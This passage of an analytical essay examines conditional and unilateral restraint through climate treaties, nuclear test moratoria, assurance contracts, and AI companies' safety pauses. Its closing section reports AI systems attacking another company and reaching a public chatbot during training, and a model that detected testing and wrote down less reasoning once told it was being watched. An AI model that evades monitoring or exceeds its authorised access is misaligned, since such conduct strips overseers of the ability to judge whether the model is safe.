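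Records of purchases are better evidence. Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) used them to study a campaign in 58 Connecticut towns, where volunteer "solar ambassadors" encouraged their neighbours to install solar panels. Ambassadors who had installed panels through the campaign recruited about 63% more residents than those who had not. The ambassadors chose whether to install, so the keenest of them, or those in the most promising towns, may have been more likely both to install panels and to recruit others. But Kraft-Todd and colleagues also ran survey experiments that randomly varied whether the ambassador had installed panels. People were again more inclined to install them if the ambassador had, apparently because they inferred that the ambassador believed in the panels.

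Solar panels, however, lower their owner's electricity bill, so a neighbour who wants only to save money has a good reason to copy someone who knows about panels and has bought some. Installing them shows that the buyer believes they are worth having, just as eating a mushroom shows that a person believes it is safe. A person who gives up flying can show that life without flights is bearable, but not that they are better off giving up flights while others keep flying, because in a prisoner's dilemma they aren't.

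### How willing people think others are

Conditional cooperators act on what they expect others to do, and those expectations seem too pessimistic. Andre and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 69% said they would. On average, respondents guessed that 43% of their compatriots would do so. People underestimated their compatriots' willingness to give in every country surveyed.

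If these answers are sincere, many people hold back because they wrongly expect few others to join them, and going first could help by correcting that mistake. But one household's example is weak evidence about a whole country. A government that publishes the survey reaches far more people without anyone having to give something up first.

The answers may not be sincere. Saying yes to an interviewer does not commit anyone to paying, and respondents who guessed 43% may have been allowing for that. A visible sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than a survey answer because it requires people to act. One per cent of income is also far less than most degrowth proposals would take from people in rich countries, so the 69% cannot be counted as support for degrowth.

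### Why others may respond by doing less

When one party goes first, others may not only fail to follow but do less than before, as the economist Hal Varian showed in 1994. Suppose Anna and Ben want lamps on their street. Anna would pay for lamps until there are 12, and Ben until there are 8. If they decide separately, Anna buys 12 and Ben buys none.

Now suppose that Anna has to decide first and cannot change her mind. If she buys nothing, Ben will buy 8. She may well prefer 8 free lamps to 12 that she pays for, in which case the street gets 8 lamps instead of 12. If she buys 4, Ben buys only 4 more, because each lamp she buys, up to the eighth, replaces one of his. Varian found that in models like this one, people never contribute more in total when they decide in turn than when they decide at the same time.

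In the ten-party example, restraint brings each party 3 units however many others join, so nobody has a reason to do less when somebody goes first. Ben does have a reason to do less, because each further lamp is worth less to him. Emissions cuts could work like the lamps if a country cares mainly about avoiding the worst warming and does less as others make that less likely.

Charities often rely on the opposite effect. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) sent letters asking for donations towards computers for a university. Some letters said the university already had 10% of the money for a computer, and others said 67%. Letters with the higher figure raised nearly six times as much. A computer is useful only once it is fully paid for, so early gifts make later ones more valuable. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* cites this result alongside a laboratory test by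 Andreoni and colleagues, in a setting like Varian's, in which contributing in turn did not raise contributions.

Going first may also weaken a party's position in later negotiations. The economist Michael Hoel (1991) studied a country that commits itself to cutting emissions before the others negotiate. To see the mechanism in the ten-party example, suppose the parties bargain over a binding rule, can pay each other, and divide the gain equally. If nobody has gone first, the rule raises each party's payoff from 0 to 20.

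A party that has promised to restrain itself whatever happens will have −7 units if the talks fail, while each of the others will have 3. If the talks succeed, the rule adds 180 units in all, or 18 for each party, so the party that went first ends with 11 and the other nine end with 21 each. Its promise has lost it 9 units, even though everybody reached the agreement.

In this example the parties still restrain themselves fully. In Hoel's model, where countries choose how much to cut, the agreement can leave total emissions higher than if no country had gone first. The harm comes from promising to hold back even if the talks fail. A party that pauses but will resume unless the others join keeps its bargaining position.

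### How much of a country's cut leaks away

When some countries cut their emissions, emissions elsewhere can rise and offset part of the cut, which is called leakage. Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 310 estimates of leakage from 25 studies, mostly based on models of the world economy. When a group of countries cut emissions and the rest did nothing, leakage was typically between 5% and 25% of the cut, with an average of 14%. If the group also taxed imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, the average fell to 6%.

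These figures are far below the two thirds at which restraint by one of the ten parties stops benefiting the group. With leakage of 14%, one party's restraint brings the ten parties 25.8 units instead of 30, and leaves that party with a net loss of about 7.4 units. Leakage on that scale gives a country little reason to say that going first would achieve nothing, though it does nothing to offset the country's own loss.

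Some models give much worse results. Babiker (2005) assumed that energy-intensive industries could relocate easily and gain economies of scale where they moved, and found leakage of up to 130%, enough to raise world emissions.

Evidence from actual policies is mixed but suggests milder effects. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no sign that the European Union's carbon market had driven manufacturing abroad. But permits were cheap for much of the period and many firms got them free, so this was not a very severe test. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) found that, for countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the carbon in imports from countries without targets rose by about 8%.

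Most of these estimates leave out what other countries might learn or copy. If one country's policy makes clean technology cheaper elsewhere, emissions abroad may fall, and leakage could be negative.

### Solar panels in Germany

Germany is the best-known example of that. A law passed in 2000 guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents, many times the market price of electricity, for every kilowatt-hour they fed into the grid over 20 years. Customers paid for this and other renewable energy subsidies through a surcharge on their bills, which reached nearly 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017.

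By the end of 2010, Germany had about 18 of the world's 40 gigawatts of solar capacity. Panels have tended to become about 20% cheaper each time the world's total capacity doubles, because manufacturers gain experience and build bigger factories. By that rule, panels in 2010 were about 17% cheaper than they would have been if Germany had installed none and other countries had installed no more than they did.

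That is a modest effect for so much money, but the calculation covers only panels installed in Germany. German demand also encouraged manufacturers, especially in China, to build the large factories that later supplied other countries. Panel prices fell by roughly 90% in the ten years after 2010. Japan's earlier subsidies, the American research that developed the panels, and Chinese authorities' support for their manufacturers also contributed to the fall.

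Other countries did not need to admire Germany or feel obliged to it. In the ten-party example, suppose the first party to act lowers the cost of restraint for the others from 10 units to 2. Each of them gains 3 units from its own restraint, so each now does best to restrain itself whatever the rest do. The first party then gets the 27 units it hoped for, whether the others are conditional cooperators or free riders.

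Only some kinds of restraint make it easier for others to follow. Germany paid extra for cleaner electricity rather than using less, and the extra payments bought experience that others could use. A household that simply buys less does not usually make it easier for anyone else to do the same, although it may help a little where people resist restraint partly to protect their status, as Schelling's hockey players did.

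### Two halts to nuclear testing

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not either. On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Advocates of going first have cited the speech ever since, and the short gap before the treaty makes the speech look effective.

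But Kennedy gave up very little. The United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous November. It could go on testing underground, and his pledge would lapse if other countries resumed atmospheric tests. By the time Kennedy spoke, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow, and Kennedy announced them in the same speech. The treaty might well have followed without the pledge.

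Still, the speech probably helped. Soviet newspapers printed it in full, and Khrushchev praised it. Both governments were under pressure over radioactive fallout, both could keep developing weapons underground, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. For this limited ban, their situation was close to a stag hunt. They needed some confidence in each other's intentions, and even a public gesture that gave up little could provide it. France and China had not finished developing their weapons and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

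In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev made a larger concession. He announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined in. It didn't join, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt, which lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

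American officials said they refused because the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests and nobody could be sure of detecting small violations. They also said the United States needed to test for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons for its security.

In 1986 the Soviet government let a group of American scientists install seismometers near its main test site, which weakened the argument about detection. American policy did not change, which suggests that the last reason was decisive. The Reagan administration preferred both sides testing to neither side testing, so it was in deadlock, and no amount of Soviet restraint could have reassured it into stopping.

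### Why only some first moves found followers

The size of the sacrifice does not explain these outcomes, since Gorbachev gave up far more than Kennedy and got less in return. A large sacrifice may prove that the party making it is sincere, but the American government kept testing partly because it wanted the tests, and not only because it doubted Soviet sincerity.

When Kennedy made his pledge, the Soviet government already wanted a ban on atmospheric tests, provided the United States kept to it. The German subsidies changed what was profitable for governments and companies that had no such wish to follow. When the Soviet Union halted its tests, the United States was content with things as they were, and the halt did not reduce the benefits of American testing.

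Later events fit this explanation. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another halt to Soviet nuclear tests, much like the one that had failed. This time Congress passed a law to suspend American tests, and they stopped in September 1992. By then the Cold War was over and the United States had far less use for new warheads.

Anyone thinking of going first should therefore find out what the others would do if they were sure someone would join them. Taking a temporary step can be one way to find out. Gorbachev's first halt to testing had an end date, and after it expired in December 1985 it was fairly clear that the United States would not follow. He could have resumed then, having lost five months of testing. Extending the halt for another year may have won him some goodwill abroad, but he was no longer learning much about what the United States would do.

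## Whether commitments can be made conditional on each other

Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing did not depend on the United States joining it, so American officials lost nothing by ignoring it. A party can instead make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to restrain itself if, and only if, specified others do too. This meets the "you first" objection because the parties restrain themselves together and none has to go first. In the ten-party example, a party that will restrain itself only if all nine others do ends at 20 or 0, never −7.

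But one such promise is rarely enough to change what anyone else does. Suppose one party offers to restrain itself if a second does. The second would give up 10 units and get back 6, so it declines. It would accept if the first offered three times as much restraint in return, much as Buffett offered three dollars for each of McConnell's, but the first would then give up 30 units and get back 12. If three parties promise to match a fourth's restraint, each of the four gives up 10 units and gets back 12, so they all gain. Conditional promises therefore work best when several parties make them at once, which can be arranged in a few ways.

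### A minimum number of members

Many treaties take effect only when enough states have ratified them. Suppose the ten parties draft an agreement that takes effect once four have signed, the smallest group that gains by restraining itself. If exactly four sign, any party that withdraws ends the agreement, and its own payoff falls from 2 units to 0.

The clause gives the other six no reason to join. Each has 12 units as an outsider and would have only 5 as a fifth member, so all six stay out. Since outsiders do better than members, all ten may also wait for others to sign. A higher minimum makes more parties decisive and raises the total for all ten, from 80 units with four members to 140 with seven, 180 with nine and 200 with ten.

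A minimum of ten produces the most when it is met, but it lets any one party block the agreement. Suppose each party has a 5% chance of refusing for reasons of its own, such as a change of government. All ten will be willing 60% of the time, and at least nine will be willing 91% of the time. If willing parties always fill the required places, a minimum of nine produces about 165 units on average and a minimum of ten about 120, so it can make sense to tolerate one free rider.

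The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including developed countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the others could not reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia had a reason to join because its ratification would bring the treaty into force, but for the same reason it could also seek concessions in return.

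A high minimum also requires a credible threat to give up the agreement if too few parties sign. If nine parties have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine can let the agreement lapse and get 0, or amend the clause and get 17 each. They would surely amend it, so the tenth can refuse and expect 27. The ninth party can reason the same way about the other eight, and so on down to four. The threat is fully credible only when the minimum is four, because three parties that went ahead without a fourth would each lose 1 unit.

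In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calls a similar result the "small coalition paradox". In his model, the members of a coalition set the carbon price that is best for them jointly. As more countries join, the price rises and a member saves more by leaving, while the remaining members still cut emissions by much more than they would alone. No coalition of more than three identical countries is stable. Ten such countries would form five pairs, with an average carbon price at only a fifth of the optimal level.

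Payments between countries might enlarge the group. Dutta and Mateen (2025) also find that a club has at most three members without payments. Half of all countries join if members can pay non-members, and all may join if any country can pay any other. Nordhaus is more doubtful about payments, because they give countries something new to dispute. If three regions share a gain of 300 units equally and a majority can change the terms, two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and a new majority can overturn any division in the same way.

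### Assurance contracts

Crowdfunding sites that collect people's money only if a project reaches its target are using a minimum participation clause. Economists call this an assurance contract. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains it with a town that needs a six-foot dike to stop a flood. If everyone helps build it, each person gains 900 units. Someone who stays at home while the others build it gains 950, and someone who works alone loses 100.

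The mayor announces that work will start only if enough people come to the town hall to finish the dike. Nobody now risks losing 100 units, but staying at home while others work is still worth 50 units more than helping. So the mayor announces instead that work will start only if everybody agrees to help. Staying at home now means a flood, so each person does best by helping if all the others will.

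The town may flood even with the contract. If the walk to the town hall takes any effort, people who expect the others to stay at home will stay at home too, and they will be right. The contract protects those who sign it, but people who expect it to fail have no reason to sign.

Tabarrok's remedy, the dominant assurance contract, pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few others did. In the case worked through in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a project would cost $800 and be worth $100 to each of ten people. An entrepreneur offers to carry it out if all ten pay $80. Suppose the bonus is $5:

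- If the other nine sign, a person who signs gains $20 and a person who refuses gets nothing.
- If anyone else refuses, a person who signs gets $5 and a person who refuses gets nothing.

Signing is better in both cases, so all ten sign and the entrepreneur never pays a bonus. He could charge each person almost $100 and make a profit of nearly $200, though Tabarrok expects competition to push the price down towards $80.

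A foundation seeking restraint from all ten parties could promise to pay each signer 1 unit if fewer than ten sign. All ten would then sign, and the foundation would spend nothing. But if one party gained only half a unit from each party's restraint, it would refuse to sign, because joint restraint would give it a payoff of −5. The foundation would then owe the other nine parties 9 units in total, and no party would restrain itself.

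This is a general difficulty with the scheme, because whoever offers the bonus has to know roughly how much people value the project. Tabarrok works out a case in which that person knows only that valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a large group, the most profitable contract requires about half of them to sign, and it succeeds only about half the time, even if the project costs nothing to carry out. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that such contracts cannot raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who are sure to value the project above some minimum.

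*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) tested refund bonuses in a laboratory. Each person's bonus was proportional to what they had offered to give. In theory, if the bonuses total no more than the project's net value, the group always funds the project and never collects them. People responded largely as predicted, though with systematic departures, and Cato Unbound reports that the bonuses increased the provision of public goods. *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (2019), a later experiment, found that the gains remained significant after subtracting the cost of the bonuses.

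*Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) found that bonuses for early contributors alone worked as well as bonuses for everybody. This suggests that an agreement could answer people who wait for others to sign first by rewarding early signatories and requiring no restraint until everyone is bound. Offering a bonus can also show confidence. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) argues that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more likely to offer one because they are less likely to have to pay it. Similarly, an advocate who expects an agreement to fail would avoid promising to pay if it does.

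### Letting the lowest pledge bind everyone

A minimum participation clause sets how many must join but not how much each must do. "Price Carbon—I Will If You Will", a chapter by MacKay, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft in *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017), proposes a rule for setting how much each must do. In its example, ten selfish players with $10 each pledge money to a common pot. A referee collects the pledges, doubles the money and divides it equally, so each player gets back only 20 cents for every dollar they put in. If players must pay what they pledged, they all pledge nothing and keep their $10.

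Now the referee changes one rule and collects from everybody only the amount of the lowest pledge. Pledging the full $10 becomes the safe choice, because a player cannot lose by it. If someone else pledges nothing, nobody pays, and if everyone pledges $10, each ends with $20. The change does not require the players to be less selfish or the referee to be stricter.

The chapter compares a common climate commitment to a speed limit. If drivers set their own limits, each would choose the speed they already wanted to drive, and enforcing those limits would be useless. People accept a lower common limit because it also slows everyone else. MacKay and his co-authors want countries to agree on a minimum carbon price, which each could reach through taxes or tradable permits while keeping the revenue. The Kyoto negotiators tried at least ten formulas for sharing out emissions cuts but agreed on none,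 and in the end each country submitted its own figure.

In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested the idea in Munich. They formed groups of four people who had different amounts of money and benefited differently from a shared project. Members chose whether to negotiate, exchanged proposals for three minutes, and then decided how much to invest. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, as countries did for the Paris Agreement. Others had to agree unanimously on a list with a separate figure for each participant. In the remaining groups, each participant proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal applied to them all.

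The table gives investment as a share of the level that would have been best for the group.

| What the group negotiated | Took part, with enforcement | Investment with enforcement | Investment without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| A separate figure for each participant | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for all | 82% | 83% | 52% |

The list of separate figures failed mainly because participants could not agree on it. Only 43% of those negotiations succeeded, although the successful ones produced commitments at 87% of the best level. When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four members the same money and benefits, the list did as well as the single minimum, at 58% against 57%. A uniform rule therefore seems to help only when the parties differ, because it removes the argument over who should do more.

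A single minimum worked better without enforcement than either of the other designs did with it. That is encouraging for countries, which have no world government to enforce their agreements. But the participants were four people in a laboratory, and many people keep small promises to strangers even when they would gain by breaking them. Governments under pressure from voters or companies under pressure from investors may behave differently.

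The lowest-pledge rule also gives great power to whoever wants restraint least. In the ten-party example, a party that gains only half a unit from each restraint would pledge zero, which would hold the other nine at zero too. Schmidt and Ockenfels accept that some of the world's 192 countries would do this. They suggest starting with a club of the main economies and drawing others in later with rewards and border taxes.

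### Penalties for staying outside

Nordhaus had already designed such a club. Its members would keep their carbon price above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside. He modelled the choices of 15 regions and examined in detail whether the United States would join, assuming a minimum price of $25 a tonne and that all other rich countries had joined. The figures below are in billions of dollars a year.

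| | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| Tariff of 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

In Nordhaus's model, no region joined the club without a tariff, whatever the carbon price. With a minimum carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation. With a minimum of $50, a 5% tariff secured nearly all of them. With a minimum of $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariff unless it was very high. So few regions joined that, at medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower with a $100 minimum than with a $50 one. In later work covering many periods, Nordhaus stresses how a club and rapid technological change interact, and finds that neither is enough alone.

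A small tariff harms mainly the country that stayed out, and Nordhaus calculates that the members would benefit from charging it. This gives tariffs an advantage over the usual threat in a repeated game, which is to stop cooperating, because a country that pollutes more to punish a free rider harms itself and everyone who kept their promises.

The ten-party example shows how a tariff and a minimum number of members reinforce each other. Suppose each member's tariff takes 1 unit from each outsider, and ignore its effect on the members. If k others have joined, a party that stays out ends with 3k − k, or 2k, and one that joins ends with 3k − 7, so joining is better only when k is above 7. A club of four cannot attract a fifth member, because its tariffs are too low, and it breaks up. But if the agreement starts only once eight have signed, it cannot start without each of those eight, and the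 ninth and tenth parties then do better by joining than by paying the tariffs. Once all ten have joined, no member gains by leaving, because its total would fall from 20 units to 18.

This assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus's model makes the same assumption, and he proposes that members change trade law to forbid retaliation. A large country outside a small club could easily ignore such a law. Iverson's *Tiered Climate Clubs* (2024) starts with a small club and asks less of other countries. The United States and the European Union would form the first tier, and countries in the second would avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. The first tier would then have a reason to raise its own price, because the second tier's prices would rise too. In Iverson's model, the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without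 coordination.

A tariff also penalizes countries that would be worse off under the agreement, along with free riders. In Nordhaus's simulations, regions were worse off with the club than without it in 12% of cases, and South Africa was especially likely to lose because its economy uses so much coal. Such a country can fairly complain that the club forces it to pay for a benefit that goes mostly to others. Members could compensate it, or exempt poor countries, as Nordhaus proposes.

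The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined several of these devices. It could take effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. Members had to stop importing the chemicals, and later products containing them, from states outside the treaty unless those states showed that they were following its rules. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

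It is hard to say how much each device contributed. The problem was also easier than climate change in several ways. Fairly few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were being developed. The American government estimated that the health benefits to Americans would far exceed the cost even if the United States acted alone, so cutting these chemicals was not a prisoner's dilemma for the country with the most influence. The trade measures mattered more for countries with less to gain, and for companies that might have moved production abroad.

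### When people miss a target they all want to reach

A group can fail to meet a condition even when every member would gain from meeting it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes an experiment in which Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a six-person group €40 and set the group a joint target of €120. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. Players kept whatever they had not contributed if the group reached the target; otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group.

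A player who contributed a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. At a risk of 90%, players in a group that contributed nothing could expect to keep only €4 each, so success was clearly better. Yet only about half of the groups facing that risk reached the target. At a risk of 10%, players who contributed nothing could expect to keep €36, so groups that missed the target were not necessarily making a mistake.

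Most groups missed the target narrowly, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*. A narrow miss is the worst way to fail, since the players have already given up much of their money. Players risked losing their contributions if the group fell short, because the experiment gave no refunds. Cautious players therefore had a reason to wait, and each round they waited left more for the others to make up. An assurance contract would have removed that risk by guaranteeing refunds.

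Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) instead varied what players knew about how much their group had to contribute to avoid a catastrophe, and about how bad the catastrophe would be. Players were in groups of ten and could announce pledges before they paid. When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 units, most groups avoided the catastrophe. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, contributions fell so far that the catastrophe became almost certain. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference.

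A known threshold makes each contributor decisive. Suppose the catastrophe would take €15 from each player. If the group is one unit short of a known threshold, the last unit is worth €15 to whoever contributes it. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 100 units, one more unit lowers the risk by only 1 percentage point and is worth 15 cents, which turns the coordination problem back into something like a prisoner's dilemma.

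A treaty should take effect at a threshold the parties set themselves, such as eight of ten countries signing, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. Anyone can check whether that threshold has been met. Nobody knows exactly how much warming will destabilise an ice sheet, and the parties can't remove that uncertainty by agreement.

### The European Union's offer of 30 per cent

In 2009 the European Union adopted a law to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% between 1990 and 2020. It offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. It repeated the offer at the Copenhagen climate conference that December, but never moved to the higher target.

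The European Union offered to cut its emissions further if other countries made "comparable" cuts, but it did not define the word. President Obama's government offered to cut American emissions by about 17% from 2005 levels. That was more than the European Union's existing pledge of 20% from 1990 levels, which came to about 14% when measured from 2005. But the American cut was only about 4% from 1990 levels. Each side could choose a base year that made the other's cut look small, and the European Union itself would decide whether others had done enough.

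A clearer offer might still have failed, because it promised other countries so little. The extra 10 percentage points equaled roughly 1% of the world's yearly emissions. For a large country that did not already want to cut its emissions, this was a small reward for an expensive policy. China and the United States might have responded to a joint offer from several large emitters, or to one that included access to markets.

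The condition may also have suited governments that did not want the higher target. In 2010 the European Commission estimated that raising the target from 20% to 30% would cost about €33 billion a year by 2020. Poland and other coal-using members opposed the increase and could point out that the condition had not been met. Emissions were more than 20% below the baseline before the pandemic and about 30% below it in 2020, so the increase the European Union withheld was less demanding than it had seemed.

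### What a credible condition contains

A promise to act "if others do", like those some AI companies have made, commits whoever makes it to little unless the other parties can tell when the condition has been met. To tell, they first need to know which parties the condition covers. If it covers "all major emitters", a country that made the promise can point to whichever country has not joined. It has much less room for excuses if the condition is that any eight of ten named countries join. The list should include enough parties to make restraint worthwhile for its members, and any party that could undo the result by itself.

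The trigger for a conditional commitment should be an event that everyone can observe, with a date by which it must happen. Kennedy's pledge to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere had a good trigger, because it depended on whether other states tested there, which the United States could detect from a distance. A carbon price is easier to compare than a list of national emissions targets, but a government can raise its carbon tax and quietly cut another tax on fuel, so the parties would have to count both. If someone has to judge whether the condition has been met, it should be someone other than the party that made the promise.

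It also matters whether the trigger is a promise or an action. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut its emissions by 6%, but they rose, and in December 2011 it announced that it would leave. Under a condition that required only signatures, Canada would have counted as compliant until then. Verification therefore has to continue after the agreement starts and be quick enough to make cheating unprofitable.

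Finally, the parties need to know what releases them. If a single breach ends the agreement, the others will be tempted to overlook the breach, as with trigger strategies. If no breach ever releases them, a member can leave and free ride on the rest. A middle course based on the club with tariffs seems workable. Members would impose tariffs on anyone who leaves but keep the agreement going as long as eight remain. Requiring notice, perhaps a year, would give the others time to win the departing member back or prepare for its absence. Canada had to give a year's notice under the Kyoto Protocol, but it faced no tariff or fine when it left.

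## What AI companies have done alone, conditionally and together

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and withhold any it found too risky until it had adequate safeguards. Since then Anthropic has weakened that promise, asked for limits on every leading company, and delayed some of its own work. OpenAI has also paused work and asked for common limits. We can judge how well "you first" answers the two companies by looking at what they gave up each time and who followed them.

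### Promises that depend on rivals

Earlier in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains why hardly anyone was willing to defend that request in a later debate. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big models anyway, so the pause would have changed nothing. The companies most worried about safety were the most likely to comply, and would have lost ground to the rest. Amodei thought little of the idea for a different reason. He writes that the models of 2023 were so weak that studying them for signs of deception would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

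Anthropic's policy avoided the first problem because it tied restraint to what a model could do instead of to a date. But Anthropic could rewrite the policy at any time. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company had promised to define its fourth level of danger, including detailed warning signs, before training a model at the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, though it had only outlined the fourth level. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

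Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Unless a few months count as a significant lead, Anthropic will seldom need to pause under the new policy.

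OpenAI's safety framework, revised in 2025, similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026).

Both clauses protect a company from holding back alone while others carry on. They let it drop precautions if a rival is careless, but do not require it to add any if a rival is careful. The conditional cooperators in the laboratory experiments gave more when others gave more, as well as less when others gave less, so these companies were promising less cooperation than the students in those experiments tended to show.

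In June 2026 Anthropic came closer to a true conditional commitment when it called for a coordinated option to slow down. The technology blog Tech Trenches described its offer to slow if every rival did the same as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". This is a fair criticism of the condition, since a single refusal would release Anthropic, but a weaker criticism of the motive, because a sincere company that feared falling behind might make the same offer. Anthropic could have answered the criticism by naming the handful of companies whose agreement would be enough.

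*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asks for even less restraint. The statement, which 1,386 people have now signed, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible, but does not ask anyone to use them yet. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that opponents tended to ignore this distinction. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

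"You could just stop" is a poor reply to most of the signatories. An engineer can resign, but cannot make a company train its models more slowly. The reply has more force against the signatories who help decide how fast their companies go, including Amodei, four other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Competitive pressure makes it harder for them to slow down, but not impossible. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that no individual actor is *willing* to stop unilaterally, which is more accurate than saying that none is able to. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, which they could do without slowing down.

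Signing the statement required little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence that the signatories would accept a real slowdown. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* makes this criticism from the opposite side to most of the statement's opponents. Its writer once recommended building a "pause button", but came to think it appealed to people mainly because nobody could object to it.

### What the companies have held back alone

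The companies have nevertheless held back several times without waiting for anyone else.

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for nearly a week | To test whether the model could help people make biological weapons |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | General release of Mythos, for about four months | The model was too dangerous for the public |
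| August 2026 | OpenAI | Much of its development work, for two weeks | Its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's unauthorised behaviour |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Training of its next model, for at least six weeks | To prevent theft and make the model behave more reliably |

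The first of these delays was short, but it came while Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei called the decision "painful", according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). The tests showed that the model was less capable than the safety team had feared. The Mythos delay probably set Anthropic back much more. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that it had likely lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", though he was estimating his own company's sacrifice.

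OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, so they are harder to interpret as restraint. A company whose software has just attacked another business has self-interested reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits and a second attack. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links the September pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

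A pause can give a company time to check whether a model is safe, but the company may still release the model without an answer. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI also stopped its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. The researchers who tested Astra found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it.

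None of these pauses seems to have led a rival to pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same month OpenAI paused and ten days after Amodei called for slower progress. This does not prove that Anthropic ignored its own advice, because releasing a finished model is different from training a stronger one. But it is what a self-interested company would do while a competitor was paused.

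Individual employees have gone first too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and posted a warning about the dangers of AI. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits the post with bringing such worries to a mass audience. Within days, the heads of several leading companies had called for slower development. The timing makes it plausible that the post influenced them, but the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed many of the same people that summer.

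### Evaluators inside the companies

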